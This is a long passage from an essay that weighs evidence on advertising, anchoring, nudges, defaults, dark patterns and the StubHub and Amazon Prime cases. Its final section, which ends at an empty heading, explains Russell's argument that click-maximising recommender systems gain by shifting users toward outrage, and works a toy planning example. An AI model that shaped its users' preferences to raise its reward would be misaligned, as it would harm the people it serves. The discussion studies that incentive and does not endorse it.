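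If sellers profit from mistakes, customers should buy less when a website shows the full price at the start, and sellers that give up hidden fees should lose business to those that keep them. The argument would be weaker if most people fell for a trick once and then avoided it. To test Calo's forecast about personal weaknesses, a company could randomly assign users to see an advertisement either at their predicted weak moments or at other times. The results would count against the forecast if both groups bought the same amount, or if the first group bought more and was just as pleased with its purchases a month later as the second.

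## The view that commercial influence is weaker than claimed

Sceptics doubt that advertising works, though most of its defenders and critics assume it does. Some sceptics also have a very low opinion of the platforms. Tim Hwang, who once worked on public policy at Google, argued in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that much online advertising is nearly worthless to the companies that buy it. Doctorow (2020) replied to Zuboff in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* that Google and Facebook are dangerous because they are monopolies rather than because they can control minds. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are, if anything, too hard to influence.

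### What people check before they believe a message

Mercier argues that if most messages had harmed the people who believed them, humans would have evolved to ignore one another, much as animals that live in caves tend to lose their sight. People instead rely on one another for most of what they know, so he infers that they must be fairly good at rejecting bad information. In an interview with Wiblin, he explained that people first compare a message to what they already believe. If the two conflict, they tend to reject the message unless it comes with a good argument or from someone they trust. Trust depends on whether the speaker is likely to know the truth and whether he has a reason to lie, so a man who trusts his brother completely may still not believe him during a game of poker.

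An advertisement does badly on all these tests. It is too short to make much of an argument, and the viewer knows that the advertiser wants her money, so she will believe it mainly if it fits what she already thinks. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, Mercier concludes that people are "largely immune to mass persuasion", including advertising and political campaigns.

Some experiments support Mercier's account of how people treat advice. When people estimate the length of the Nile and then see a stranger's estimate, they move about a third of the way towards it on average, which is cautious but not stubborn. The claim that people are "largely immune" is much stronger. Defences that evolved in small groups may not work as well against companies that can test thousands of messages, just as tastes that evolved before crisps existed can lead people to overeat. When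 Wiblin raised this comparison, Mercier answered that even overweight people miss the right number of calories by only about 10 per cent. But small errors can matter, since a small daily surplus is enough to make someone obese over several years.

A seller also doesn't have to contradict what people believe. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* points out that people are still open to deception that fits their existing views. Someone who thinks natural remedies are safe needs little persuading to buy a herbal one. Doctorow says that most successful frauds fill a gap in people's knowledge. He once treated his daughter's head lice with olive oil because a daycare worker recommended it and he knew nothing about lice.

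Mercier's argument is about beliefs, but many sales techniques aim only to influence a choice. A countdown timer on a payment page can hurry a shopper without changing her opinion of the product. Doctorow accepts that such techniques can be "devastatingly effective", at least for a while. Mercier says that gambling also involves different mental mechanisms from the ones he studies. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that advertisers can easily overturn people's beliefs, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they can sell things.

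Mercier told Wiblin that he wasn't worried about persuasion by AI, but his own theory gives some reason to worry, because a chatbot, unlike an advertisement, can answer objections and argue at length. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, thinks that persuasion is generally hard and measured changes of opinion may not last. But he also says that dialogue persuades better than broadcasting, and that language models can hold such conversations on a large scale.

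### Rival persuaders

Influence can also be real without changing the result. If two candidates each use advertising to win over 1 per cent of the electorate from the other, the result is the same as if neither had advertised, yet either would lose ground by stopping. An experiment that withheld one candidate's advertisements would find an effect, while a comparison of expensive elections with cheap ones might find none, and both findings would be correct.

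Rival messages cancel out only if they push in opposite directions with similar force. Deodorant makers all encourage worry about sweat, so competition between them doesn't offset it. A political campaign may also face little resistance if it has ten times its opponent's money or if the opponent never sees its targeted messages.

Doctorow thinks competition weakens techniques for holding attention in another way. When one company finds a technique that works, the others copy it until users stop noticing, a process he compares to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. His example is Zynga, the maker of the Facebook game *FarmVille*, which had lost half its users by 2013, two years after its peak. Banner advertisements followed a similar course. According to TVREV's *Why Attention Is A Bubble That Won't Burst*, 44 per cent of people who saw the first ones in 1994 clicked on them, compared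 with 0.46 per cent for a similar advertisement in 2018. (Clicks are a poor measure of sales, however, and in 1994 any banner was a novelty.)

Zuboff takes the amount of data platforms collect as a sign of how much power it gives them. Doctorow suggests that they may need more and more data because each technique for influencing people wears out so quickly. The amount they collect doesn't by itself show which of them is right. People can also tire of one technique without tiring of the whole service. Instagram's internal milestones had daily use rising every year, so the company evidently didn't expect its users to become immune.

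### Sales claims

Anyone who sells influence has a reason to exaggerate it. Hwang writes about programmatic advertising, in which software buys and sells advertising space automatically, usually by auction. Publishers Weekly's *Subprime Attention Crisis* quotes him on the "systemic incentives to oversell" that space. Buyers don't always have a reason to object, since a marketing manager who proves that half her budget is wasted may lose that half. Hwang told Solis, in *One Weird Trick for Destroying the Digital Economy*, that some people in the business encourage one another to look away, while others insist that the advertisements work but say they can't show him the data.

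Platforms also measure much of what they sell. Facebook once overstated the average time people spent watching videos by 60 to 80 per cent, because it divided the total viewing time by too few viewers. If 100 people watch a video for a total of 600 seconds, the average is 6 seconds. If the platform leaves out the 40 people who watched least but still counts all 600 seconds, it will report an average of 10 seconds.

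TVREV also reports that JPMorgan Chase cut the number of websites carrying its advertisements from 400,000 to 5,000 and saw no change in its results. In a 2020 study of British programmatic advertising, which TVREV also cites, 15 per cent of the money went to costs that nobody could explain. Both examples are good evidence of waste, but they don't show that advertising fails when the right people see it. The 5,000 sites JPMorgan Chase kept may have accounted for all of its advertising's effect.

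Hwang went further and compared the market to the subprime mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis. He warned that it could collapse if enough buyers lost faith, and proposed a "controlled demolition" to limit the damage. Barrett (2022), in *Tim Hwang, Subprime Attention Crisis*, praises his evidence of fraud and secrecy but finds the comparison unconvincing. The mortgage bubble burst when borrowers stopped paying their debts, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in advertising. The market has not collapsed so far, and TVREV puts programmatic spending at over $380 billion, or 89.3 per cent of the world's spending on display advertising. TVREV argues that the losses already exist, but nobody declares them because the industry records whether an advertisement was on the screen, not whether anyone paid attention to it. If buyers can't tell what they are getting, though, the growth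 in spending is poor evidence for either side.

Doctorow writes that critics distrust almost everything technology companies say, yet believe what those companies tell advertisers about their power to persuade. Much of the alarm about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that offered to target voters by personality, began with the firm's own account of what it could do. Doctorow's point is a strong objection to Zuboff, because her argument depends on platforms being able to modify behaviour, not just claiming that they can.

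Doctorow thinks platforms are harmful even if their advertising is weak. He argues that engagement optimisation is partly a result of ineffective advertising, because a platform that earns very little from each advertisement has to show many of them, so it needs people to keep scrolling and promotes whatever provokes them. He also thinks that monopoly gives companies a more lasting kind of influence. Google handled more than 86 per cent of web searches when he wrote, so a false answer at the top of its results could mislead much of the public. Schneier (2020), in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, replied that surveillance and monopoly are both to blame.

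### Buyers who would have bought anyway

Platforms can honestly report impressive figures by showing ads to people who were already likely to buy. Doctorow's example is a company that advertises nappies around maternity wards. The people there buy far more nappies than other people do, but mostly because they have babies rather than because they saw the ads.

Suppose the company shows an advertisement to 100,000 new parents, and 5 per cent of them buy its nappies. If a randomised test finds that 4.8 per cent would have bought them without seeing the advertisement, it added 0.2 percentage points, or 200 customers. Comparing the new parents with everyone else, of whom 1 per cent buy the nappies, would put the effect at 4 points, or 4,000 customers. As with the shoe advertisement, most of those customers would have bought anyway.

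Better targeting can make the error worse. If 9.9 per cent of the parents the platform targets would buy the nappies anyway, and the advertisement raises this to 10 per cent, its apparent effect grows to 9 points while its true effect falls to 0.1 points. Selection can also hide an effect. If a company advertises to former customers, who rarely buy, they may still buy less than everyone else even if the advertisement worked.

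Critics can make the same mistake. If people who see many extreme political posts hold extreme views, the posts may have changed their minds, or the platform may have shown them posts that matched views they already held. Doctorow stresses that finding people who secretly agree with you isn't the same as convincing them. But finding them can still have large consequences, because people who share a view can organise once they find one another.

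### Whether small effects matter

An effect of 0.2 percentage points can be worth paying for. If the nappy company spends 5 cents on each of 100,000 parents, its campaign costs $5,000, or $25 for each of the 200 extra customers. The company loses money if each new customer brings in $10 of profit, but makes money if each keeps buying for two years and brings in $60. Doctorow remarks that tripling the rate at which people buy something sounds much less impressive if the rate is still below 1 per cent. That is a good reply to claims of mind control, although the seller has still tripled its sales.

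A company needs a large randomised test to settle whether a campaign pays. With 10,000 parents in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points either way, three times the 0.2-point effect the company is looking for. It would need about 180,000 parents in each group to have a good chance of detecting that effect. A small test that finds no effect is therefore weak support for the sceptics.

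Advertising can be profitable without harming buyers. Mercier accepts that it can make money by moving people between nearly identical products, such as two brands of toothpaste, with little effect on them. He also lists cigarettes among these products. Switching brands may make little difference to a smoker, but an advertisement that persuades someone to start smoking does great harm.

Small effects can also decide close elections. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. An advertisement that reached 200,000 Bush voters and made 0.2 per cent of them switch to Al Gore would have changed the result, but so could many other things, including the weather and the design of the ballot paper. To show that a campaign decided an election, researchers would need to measure its effect on actual votes, after the other side had responded,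 with a margin of error smaller than the winning margin. The possibility of a close result helps explain why campaigns bother with small effects, but researchers can rarely measure those effects precisely enough to tell which ones changed a result.

Another reply is that small effects accumulate. Suppose each weekly advertisement raises the chance that someone will buy a product by 0.2 percentage points. If none of the effect fades, the total increase will reach 10 points after 50 weeks. If half of the accumulated effect disappears every week, the total will never exceed 0.4 points. Only an experiment that varies people's exposure for months, and keeps measuring after the advertisements stop, can show which case is closer to the truth. But the high-exposure and low-exposure groups would both live among people who had seen the advertisements, so the experiment would miss much of any change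 in the wider culture.

Doctorow agrees that persuasion can slowly change a society, but doubts that even brutal propaganda changes it permanently. He points out that Nazi ideology was largely discredited in Germany after the war, despite twelve years of compulsory broadcasts and control of the schools. However, the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported in 2015 that half a century after the war, Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. The effect was greatest where antisemitism was already common, which fits Mercier's view that people accept what agrees with their existing beliefs. The study also shows that such influence can last a lifetime, though a state that controls a child's schooling has far more power than any advertiser.

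A small average effect may also come from a few people who are easily influenced. Suppose gambling advertisements increase the losses of a million people by an average of $1. The harm is trivial if everyone loses a dollar, but if 1,000 people lose $1,000 each and the rest lose nothing, some of those 1,000 won't be able to pay their rent. Mercier and Doctorow both accept that a minority gets into serious trouble with gambling. Doctorow considers manipulating such people a real concern but not a threat to society, and argues that platforms couldn't survive on the fractions of a penny they earn from them. But the casino that buys the advertisement keeps most of the $1,000, so it can afford to outbid other advertisers to reach these people.

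To find out how common this is, researchers would need to assign gambling advertisements at random and record each person's losses. They would also need to name in advance the people they expected to be susceptible, because anyone who compares enough groups afterwards will find one that looks susceptible by chance. Observing that heavy gamblers see more gambling advertisements isn't enough, because platforms aim them at people who already gamble.

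## How far purchases can be moved by anchors, defaults and page design

Sellers can sometimes influence purchases by changing the page where people buy a product, without changing what they think of it. This should work best on buyers who have no firm idea of what the product is worth to them. Someone who knows that a keyboard is worth $40 to her will buy it for $35 and refuse it at $45, but a buyer who thinks it might be worth anything from $15 to $60 may take the price on the screen as a guide.

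### Arbitrary anchors

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested how vague people's valuations are by giving them an obviously meaningless price. They showed 55 MIT business students six products, with an average shop price of about $70, without mentioning their prices. Each student turned the last two digits of her social security number into a dollar price, said whether she would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most she would pay for it. Psychologists call a number like that first price an anchor.

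The students had a reason to answer honestly, because each of them might really have to buy one of the products. If the sale depended on a student's stated maximum, a random draw set the price, and she bought the product only if the price was no higher than that maximum. Understating her maximum therefore couldn't lower the price, but it could stop her from buying a product at a price she was willing to pay.

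| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Ordinary wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth of the class was only about 11 people, so these averages are rough. But the pattern also holds when the class is split in half. Students with above-median numbers offered 57 to 107 per cent more than the others, depending on the product.

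More than 95 per cent of the students still valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one, and the price set by her number is $25. She could reasonably say yes or no to either bottle. If she happens to accept the ordinary wine at $25, her later answers have to be consistent with that, so she must value the rare wine at more than $25.

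This is a problem for anyone who infers people's preferences from their purchases. Whatever their digits, these students would pay more for better wine and buy less when prices rose, but different digits would have led them to pay very different prices. An economist who saw only their purchases might wrongly conclude that they were acting on settled values. Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that even people who buy at random within their budgets will buy less of a good when its price goes up.

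### Attempts to repeat the result

In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price. They asked some people whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated the smallest payment they would accept for listening to noises of various lengths. People first asked about 50 cents wanted an average of 60 cents, compared with 40 cents for people first asked about 10 cents.

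Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated this with 116 students in Bologna. The averages were 25 and 20 cents. This gap of about 29 per cent was roughly half the original and could easily be due to chance. They followed the original method and counted every answer above a dollar as $1.01, which limited the effect of a few very high answers. When they used the answers as given, the gap disappeared.

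Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied that the result was too imprecise to count as a failed replication. Nearly half of the answers were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to push them down, and the data were consistent with either no effect or a fairly large one. Maniadis and colleagues also warned against drawing conclusions from their one small experiment. They were more interested in how much to trust a surprising result that nobody has repeated.

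Suppose researchers test 1,000 surprising ideas, of which 100 are true. If their experiments detect 80 per cent of the true ideas and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the false ones, they will report 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so a reported finding has a 64 per cent chance of being true. If other researchers repeat all 125 experiments equally well, about 64 true findings and 2 false ones will survive, so a surviving finding has about a 97 per cent chance of being true. Repeating the original noise experiment is especially useful because its data are lost. In 2021, a journal also retracted a different paper that Ariely had co-written, after its data turned out to be fabricated. He denies having fabricated them.

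Later attempts to replicate anchoring effects have had conflicting results. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, who found "very weak anchoring effects" for ordinary goods and none for lottery tickets. But Simonsohn repeats the social security experiment with his students every year, and he and his colleagues report that it works. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* compares the procedures behind the conflicting results and concludes that anchoring generally holds across different procedures, participants and settings.

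The largest review, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 results on all kinds of judgement, many unrelated to prices. The average difference between high and low anchors was 0.825 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 80th percentile, and it stayed large after correcting for unpublished studies. But the effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number and when people had money at stake. The students in 2003 had random anchors and money at stake, so the huge differences between them now look unusual. When 316 people in Amsterdam rolled a die to set the first price for a bottle of wine, the number had no detectable effect on the price they then wanted for it.

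Shops rarely use random numbers, however. When a page shows a coat for $70 beside a crossed-out price of $120, the higher price looks like information about the coat. The buyer may be right to take it into account if the shop really charged $120 last month. But if the shop invented the figure, it can mislead her about the coat even if her preferences are definite. So the weak results for random anchors are evidence against the idea that valuations are mostly arbitrary, but they don't show that crossed-out prices are harmless.

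### Swapped jam and displayed ratings

People can also fail to notice when they don't get what they chose. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall in a Swedish supermarket and asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams and two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. After each tasting, one researcher asked the shopper how much she liked the sample while the other closed the jar and quietly turned it over. Once the shopper had picked her favourite, she tasted what she thought was the same jam again and explained why she preferred it. The researchers did this once with each shopper, using either the jams or the teas.

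Shoppers objected immediately to only about 14 per cent of the swaps. They detected about a third in all, even counting those who claimed at the end to have noticed and those who said only that the taste or smell had somehow changed. The researchers had chosen fairly distinct pairs, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Promising shoppers a jar or packet of their favourite to take home didn't make them more alert. With tea, those expecting the gift detected 20 per cent of the swaps, compared with 46 per cent for those who weren't.

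Some shoppers may have noticed the switch but been too polite to say so, although the researchers gave them two chances at the end. The tasting also removed the labels and prices that shoppers normally rely on, and few people would fail to notice if a shop delivered the wrong brand. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that people can reliably report why they like what they choose, since many of these shoppers gave reasons for preferring a jam they had just rejected. A platform that asks users why they liked a video may get similarly unreliable answers.

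A recommender system can influence the preferences people report by telling them how much they will like something. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on this. In the first, described in an earlier version of the paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, the researchers showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known comedy. They gave most viewers a made-up prediction, supposedly from a recommender system, that they would rate the episode either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5.

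People's ratings moved towards the number on the screen. They moved less when the researchers described the system as a tentative early version, which suggests that viewers treated the number as information and gave it less weight if the source seemed poor. In the later experiments, the researchers raised or lowered real predictions, and people's ratings shifted roughly in proportion to the change. In similar experiments with songs, each extra star in the displayed rating raised the amount people would pay for a song by 10 to 15 per cent, according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School.

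These ratings then go back into the system. Suppose a viewer would have given a film 3 stars, but the system displays a prediction of 4.5 and she gives it 3.5. The prediction was wrong by 1.5 stars but now seems wrong by only 1, and the system will base later recommendations on a rating it partly caused. The company could sincerely report that its predictions are accurate. The viewer may have enjoyed the film more because of the prediction, or she may only have rated it higher, and the experiments can't easily distinguish the two.

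### The dispute over nudges

Researchers have tested hundreds of other ways to present a choice, mostly for good causes such as saving, healthy eating and paying taxes on time. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies covering over two million people. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 67th percentile.

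Later that year Maximilian Maier and colleagues analysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got an average effect of 0.04 SD, with a range of uncertainty that reached down to zero. Their estimate is lower because it adjusts for unpublished results. Researchers and journals prefer experiments that work, so published studies tend to overstate the average effect. Maier and colleagues estimated the influence of the missing results from patterns in the published ones. If small studies report much larger effects than big ones, and results that narrowly miss statistical significance are strangely rare, some studies with disappointing results probably went unpublished.

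This kind of estimate depends on assumptions. Small studies might really have larger effects, for instance because the researchers took more trouble over each participant. A better check is to use a set of experiments with none missing, as Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos did in *RCTs to Scale* (2022). Two organisations that run trials for American government bodies gave them their full records, covering 126 trials and 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, while the average in 26 comparable trials from academic journals was 8.7 points.

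The size of the trials helps explain how the effects reported in journals could be so inflated. The median nudge was tested on 484 people in the academic trials and about 10,000 in the government ones. If roughly a quarter of people would act without a nudge, a trial with 484 people in each of two groups needs a difference of about 5.5 percentage points to reach statistical significance. A nudge that truly adds 1.4 points would reach that threshold only if chance made its effect look about four times as large, so a journal that published only significant results would one-sidedly report inflated effects. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap between the academic and government results to selective publication, which the small samples made worse. Most of the rest reflects differences in what the trials were trying to do.

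The low averages shouldn't reassure shoppers very much. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied a great deal between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the typical one does nothing. A big online shop can test nudges on millions of visitors and keep only those that work. Also, public agencies mostly sent letters and emails, which people can ignore, and rarely changed defaults.

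### Why defaults are different

A default is the option people get if they don't choose. In 2015 Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz reported an experiment with nearly 42,000 German households on an electricity supplier's website. A tick box let customers choose renewable power for a little more money. Renewable power made up 7.2 per cent of the contracts when the box started empty and 69.1 per cent when it started ticked.

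At most 7.2 per cent of these customers would have chosen green power under either design, and at most 30.9 per cent would have refused it under either. The remaining 62 per cent or so took whichever option the supplier had made the default, assuming that hardly anyone would reject an option simply because it was the default. Their contracts are almost no evidence of what they wanted. Under either design, the supplier could have reported, with some truth, that customers had chosen freely.

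In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 SD, well above the average for nudges in general. They give three reasons why defaults work: accepting one takes no effort, people may take it as advice about what is normal or sensible, and giving up an option that already seems to be theirs can feel like a loss. Defaults also work on people who never read the page, whereas a persuasive message needs at least a moment's attention. Selective publication affects studies of defaults as it does other studies, and Maier and colleagues couldn't tell whether the broader category that includes defaults has an effect on average. But selective publication can't explain a difference of 62 points in a trial of that size.

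The most valuable default for sellers is probably the subscription that renews automatically. Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney measured its effect in *Selling Subscriptions* (2025) by studying what happened when customers' bank cards expired or were replaced. Customers with a new card usually have to enter their details again, so they must actively decide to stay. Cancellations jumped at those moments, which implies that many people had been paying for services they no longer wanted enough to renew. The economists estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14 per cent and more than 200 per cent across ten popular services.

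Some buyers avoid subscriptions that renew automatically. When Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain offered trial subscriptions to a European newspaper, between a quarter and about a third fewer readers accepted if the subscription would renew automatically than if it would end after the trial. The readers put off by automatic renewal had correctly guessed that they might forget to cancel. This gives some support to the idea that competition can discipline sellers, but most people who would have accepted a trial that ended also accepted one that renewed.

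### What purchase pages do

Dark patterns apply these findings to shoppers. A pre-ticked box for travel insurance relies on the default effect. Holding back a fee until the last page lets a seller attract a customer with a low first price, and by the time she sees the fee she has spent ten minutes choosing seats. A countdown or a notice that only two are left gives her a reason to stop comparing options. A difficult cancellation process makes it harder to leave a subscription that continues by default.

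In *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues measured how common such designs are. Their software visited about 11,000 shopping websites, put products in the basket and went as far as the checkout. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the sites, or about 11 per cent. More popular sites were more likely to have them. Low-stock notices (632) and countdown timers (393) made up more than half of the total. On 140 sites the countdown was false, because the timer restarted or the offer continued after the timer reached zero.

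The true share was probably higher than 11 per cent, since the software could recognise only patterns that appeared as text. That figure is also a poor guide to subscription services. In 2024 an international network of consumer-protection agencies examined 642 websites and apps that sell subscriptions, and found at least one possible dark pattern on about 76 per cent of them.

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested whether dark patterns work, which counting them can't show. At the end of a survey about privacy, the researchers told nearly 2,000 Americans that they were about to join a paid identity-protection service but could refuse. One group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining, and 11.3 per cent accepted. Another group had to click "other options" to refuse and then confirm that they didn't want to protect their data, and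 25.8 per cent accepted. A third group also had to sit through several pages of information, with a timer that stopped them from moving on, and then answer a confusingly worded question. In that group, 41.9 per cent accepted.

The service cost $8.99 a month for some participants and $38.99 for others, but this made no noticeable difference. Nobody actually paid, and some people may have suspected they wouldn't have to, so the exact rates might not hold for a real shop, though all three groups had the same reason to be suspicious. The longest version also annoyed people. The milder one more than doubled sign-ups with little sign of anger, which suggests it would be the better choice for a company worried about its reputation.

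In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were the most effective, while messages urging people to act at once didn't increase purchases. The dark patterns that Mathur's software found most often therefore had weaker evidence behind them than some rarer ones. It found only nine trick questions and five cases of hidden costs, though those are harder for software to spot. Urgency may also work better for concert tickets, which can sell out, than for identity protection.

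Luguri and Strahilevitz found that people with less education were more likely to give in to the milder design. But in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Vulnerability* (2025), Amit Zac and colleagues found that people of all kinds were susceptible to dark patterns, and that age, income and education did little to predict who would be. If that is right, a company can't make dark patterns harmless by keeping them away from old and poor people.

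### The StubHub experiment

The best evidence on hidden fees comes from an experiment by StubHub, an American website for reselling event tickets, which Thomas Blake, Sarah Moshary and colleagues analysed in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (2021). In 2015 StubHub was showing the full price from the start. It then randomly divided several million visitors into two groups. One group still saw the full price throughout, while the other saw a lower price until the checkout, where StubHub added fees of roughly 15 per cent of the ticket price.

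Visitors who saw the fees late were 14.1 per cent more likely to buy a ticket, and those who bought chose tickets that were 5.7 per cent more expensive. Together these effects raised spending by about 21 per cent. More people in this group left at the checkout, when the fees appeared, but so many more had reached it that purchases still rose. Having met the fees before didn't fully protect experienced customers. StubHub soon began showing fees late to everyone.

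This confirms the critics' prediction that people buy less when a website shows the full price at the start. Everyone in the experiment saw the full price before paying, and those who still wanted the ticket got it, as a defender could point out. But on average the same people would have bought less and chosen cheaper seats if they had known the full price while comparing them, so it is hard to see the extra purchases as better informed.

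The 21 per cent may overstate the effect of a law that makes every seller show full prices, as American rules have done for event tickets since May 2025. Some visitors who saw StubHub's full prices may have left for a rival whose prices only looked lower, and they would have had less reason to leave if the rival had also shown its fees. For the same reason, an honest seller might lose too many sales if it were the only one to show full prices.

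### Amazon Prime

Amazon used several of these techniques on a very large scale, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. The FTC sued the company in June 2023 over Prime, a paid membership that includes faster delivery and films. It alleged that Amazon repeatedly offered Prime to shoppers while they were paying for something else, and made the option to decline hard to find. It also alleged that some buttons didn't make clear that pressing them would start a membership that renewed automatically.

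Members who wanted to leave Amazon Prime had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon's staff called this process Iliad, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Business Insider reported in 2022, from internal documents, that cancellations fell by 14 per cent at one point after Amazon introduced it. Because this figure compares different periods, other changes may have contributed. The FTC also alleged that executives had rejected or delayed clearer pages because those pages reduced sign-ups. If so, Amazon had run its own experiments on how page design affected sign-ups.

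In September 2025, just before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' payment details before telling them the terms of Prime membership. A few days later the company settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing, with $1 billion as a penalty and $1.5 billion for refunds. It also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

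The FTC estimated that 35 million customers had joined without wanting to or had struggled to leave. The case settled, so no court tested that estimate. Automatic refunds of up to $51 went to people who had joined through certain pages and then barely used the benefits. These criteria are a sensible but imperfect way to find unwanted memberships. They can include someone who joined on purpose and then forgot about it, and miss someone who joined by accident but now uses the free delivery every week.

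### Whether a changed choice becomes a taste

A misleading button may give someone a lasting preference if they sign up for a membership by accident and then come to rely on its free delivery. Most experiments on purchases end at the purchase or soon afterwards, so they can't show how often this happens.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed 40 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They sometimes used a card trick to hand people the face they had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen. Later in the session, everyone chose again from the same pairs. People repeated their original choice 93 per cent of the time when there had been no trick, but only 57 per cent after a trick. When they rated every photograph separately at the end, they also gave higher marks to the rejected faces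 they had been handed. Believing they had chosen a face seems to have made people like it more.

This happened within one session and involved photographs of strangers. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues used a similar trick on people's answers to political questions. Some of the change in their views remained a week later, especially if they had argued for the position they wrongly thought was theirs. A week is still short compared with the year it might take to learn to enjoy bitter beer.

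Studies of defaults often follow people for years, but people can keep a default without coming to prefer it. When two Swiss electricity suppliers made green power the default, around 80 per cent of customers accepted it, and most still had it several years later. They may have come to care about renewable energy, or they may never have looked at the contract again. The effect of a default can also fade. James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues (2024) found that automatic enrolment in American workplace pensions raised long-run saving by only about 0.6 per cent of income, partly because people withdrew the money when they changed jobs.

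To find out whether an influence has a lasting effect, researchers would have to remove it and ask people to choose again. Suppose an online supermarket put oat milk in the weekly baskets of a random half of its customers for six months, and cow's milk in the rest. It would then empty everyone's saved basket and ask them to pick a milk, with nothing selected in advance. If 21 per cent of the oat-milk group picked oat milk, compared with 20 per cent of the others, the default would have changed six months of purchases and almost nothing else. If 35 per cent of the oat-milk group picked it, and most of them were still buying it a year later, the default would have had a lasting effect on what they bought.

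That could still be a habit, or a new belief that oat milk is healthier. A blind tasting would help show whether people had come to prefer the flavour, if the researchers also checked how consistently they could recognise it. Telling people how the change had come about, then asking whether they were glad of it, would get closer to their reflective preferences. Large online shops already have most of what they need to run such a test, but they earn money from the purchases whichever explanation is right.

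## Whether engagement optimisation gives a system reason to change its users

A supermarket's default may give someone a taste for oat milk by accident, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks social media feeds have a standing reason to change people. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that software built to maximise clicks will get more of them if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He thought people with extreme political views were easier to predict, and he named the resurgence of fascism as one of the consequences. All of this can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

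Predictable users aren't always profitable, since someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. Predictable users raise the score of software judged on the accuracy of its guesses, but software judged on clicks scores higher with users who are easy to please. Russell's argument applies in both cases, provided that the software can affect what its users are like and that its score depends on what they do later.

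### A feed as a decision process

Researchers usually study this with a Markov decision process. The state is everything about the user that affects how she will respond, such as her current interests. In each round the system shows an item and receives a reward, for instance 1 if she clicks and 0 if she doesn't. A transition rule gives the chance that the item moves her into a different state. The horizon is the number of rounds whose rewards the system counts when it chooses an item. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over that horizon.

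Suppose a feed can show calm items or outrage items. The user clicks on a calm item with probability 0.5. At first she clicks on an outrage item with probability 0.4, but this rises by 0.1 each time she sees one, up to 0.9.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm items only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 each | 5.0 |
| Outrage items only | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 each | 7.5 |

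A system with a horizon of one round shows a calm item, because its expected clicks are 0.5, compared with 0.4 for outrage. The user doesn't change, so the system makes the same choice every time, for an expected total of 5 clicks in ten rounds. A system that plans all ten rounds shows outrage throughout, for an expected total of 7.5. It loses a tenth of a click in the first round but gains more than that in later ones. The two strategies tie with a horizon of three rounds, and outrage yields more clicks with four or more.

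The planner does not need a concept of outrage. The same numbers could apply to a guitar course with dull early lessons, and a one-step system would never recommend that course. The result also depends on the user staying. If each outrage item carried a 10 per cent chance that she would leave permanently, ten of them would bring only about 4.5 expected clicks, and the planner would do best to show only calm items.

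### Incentives that training can reveal

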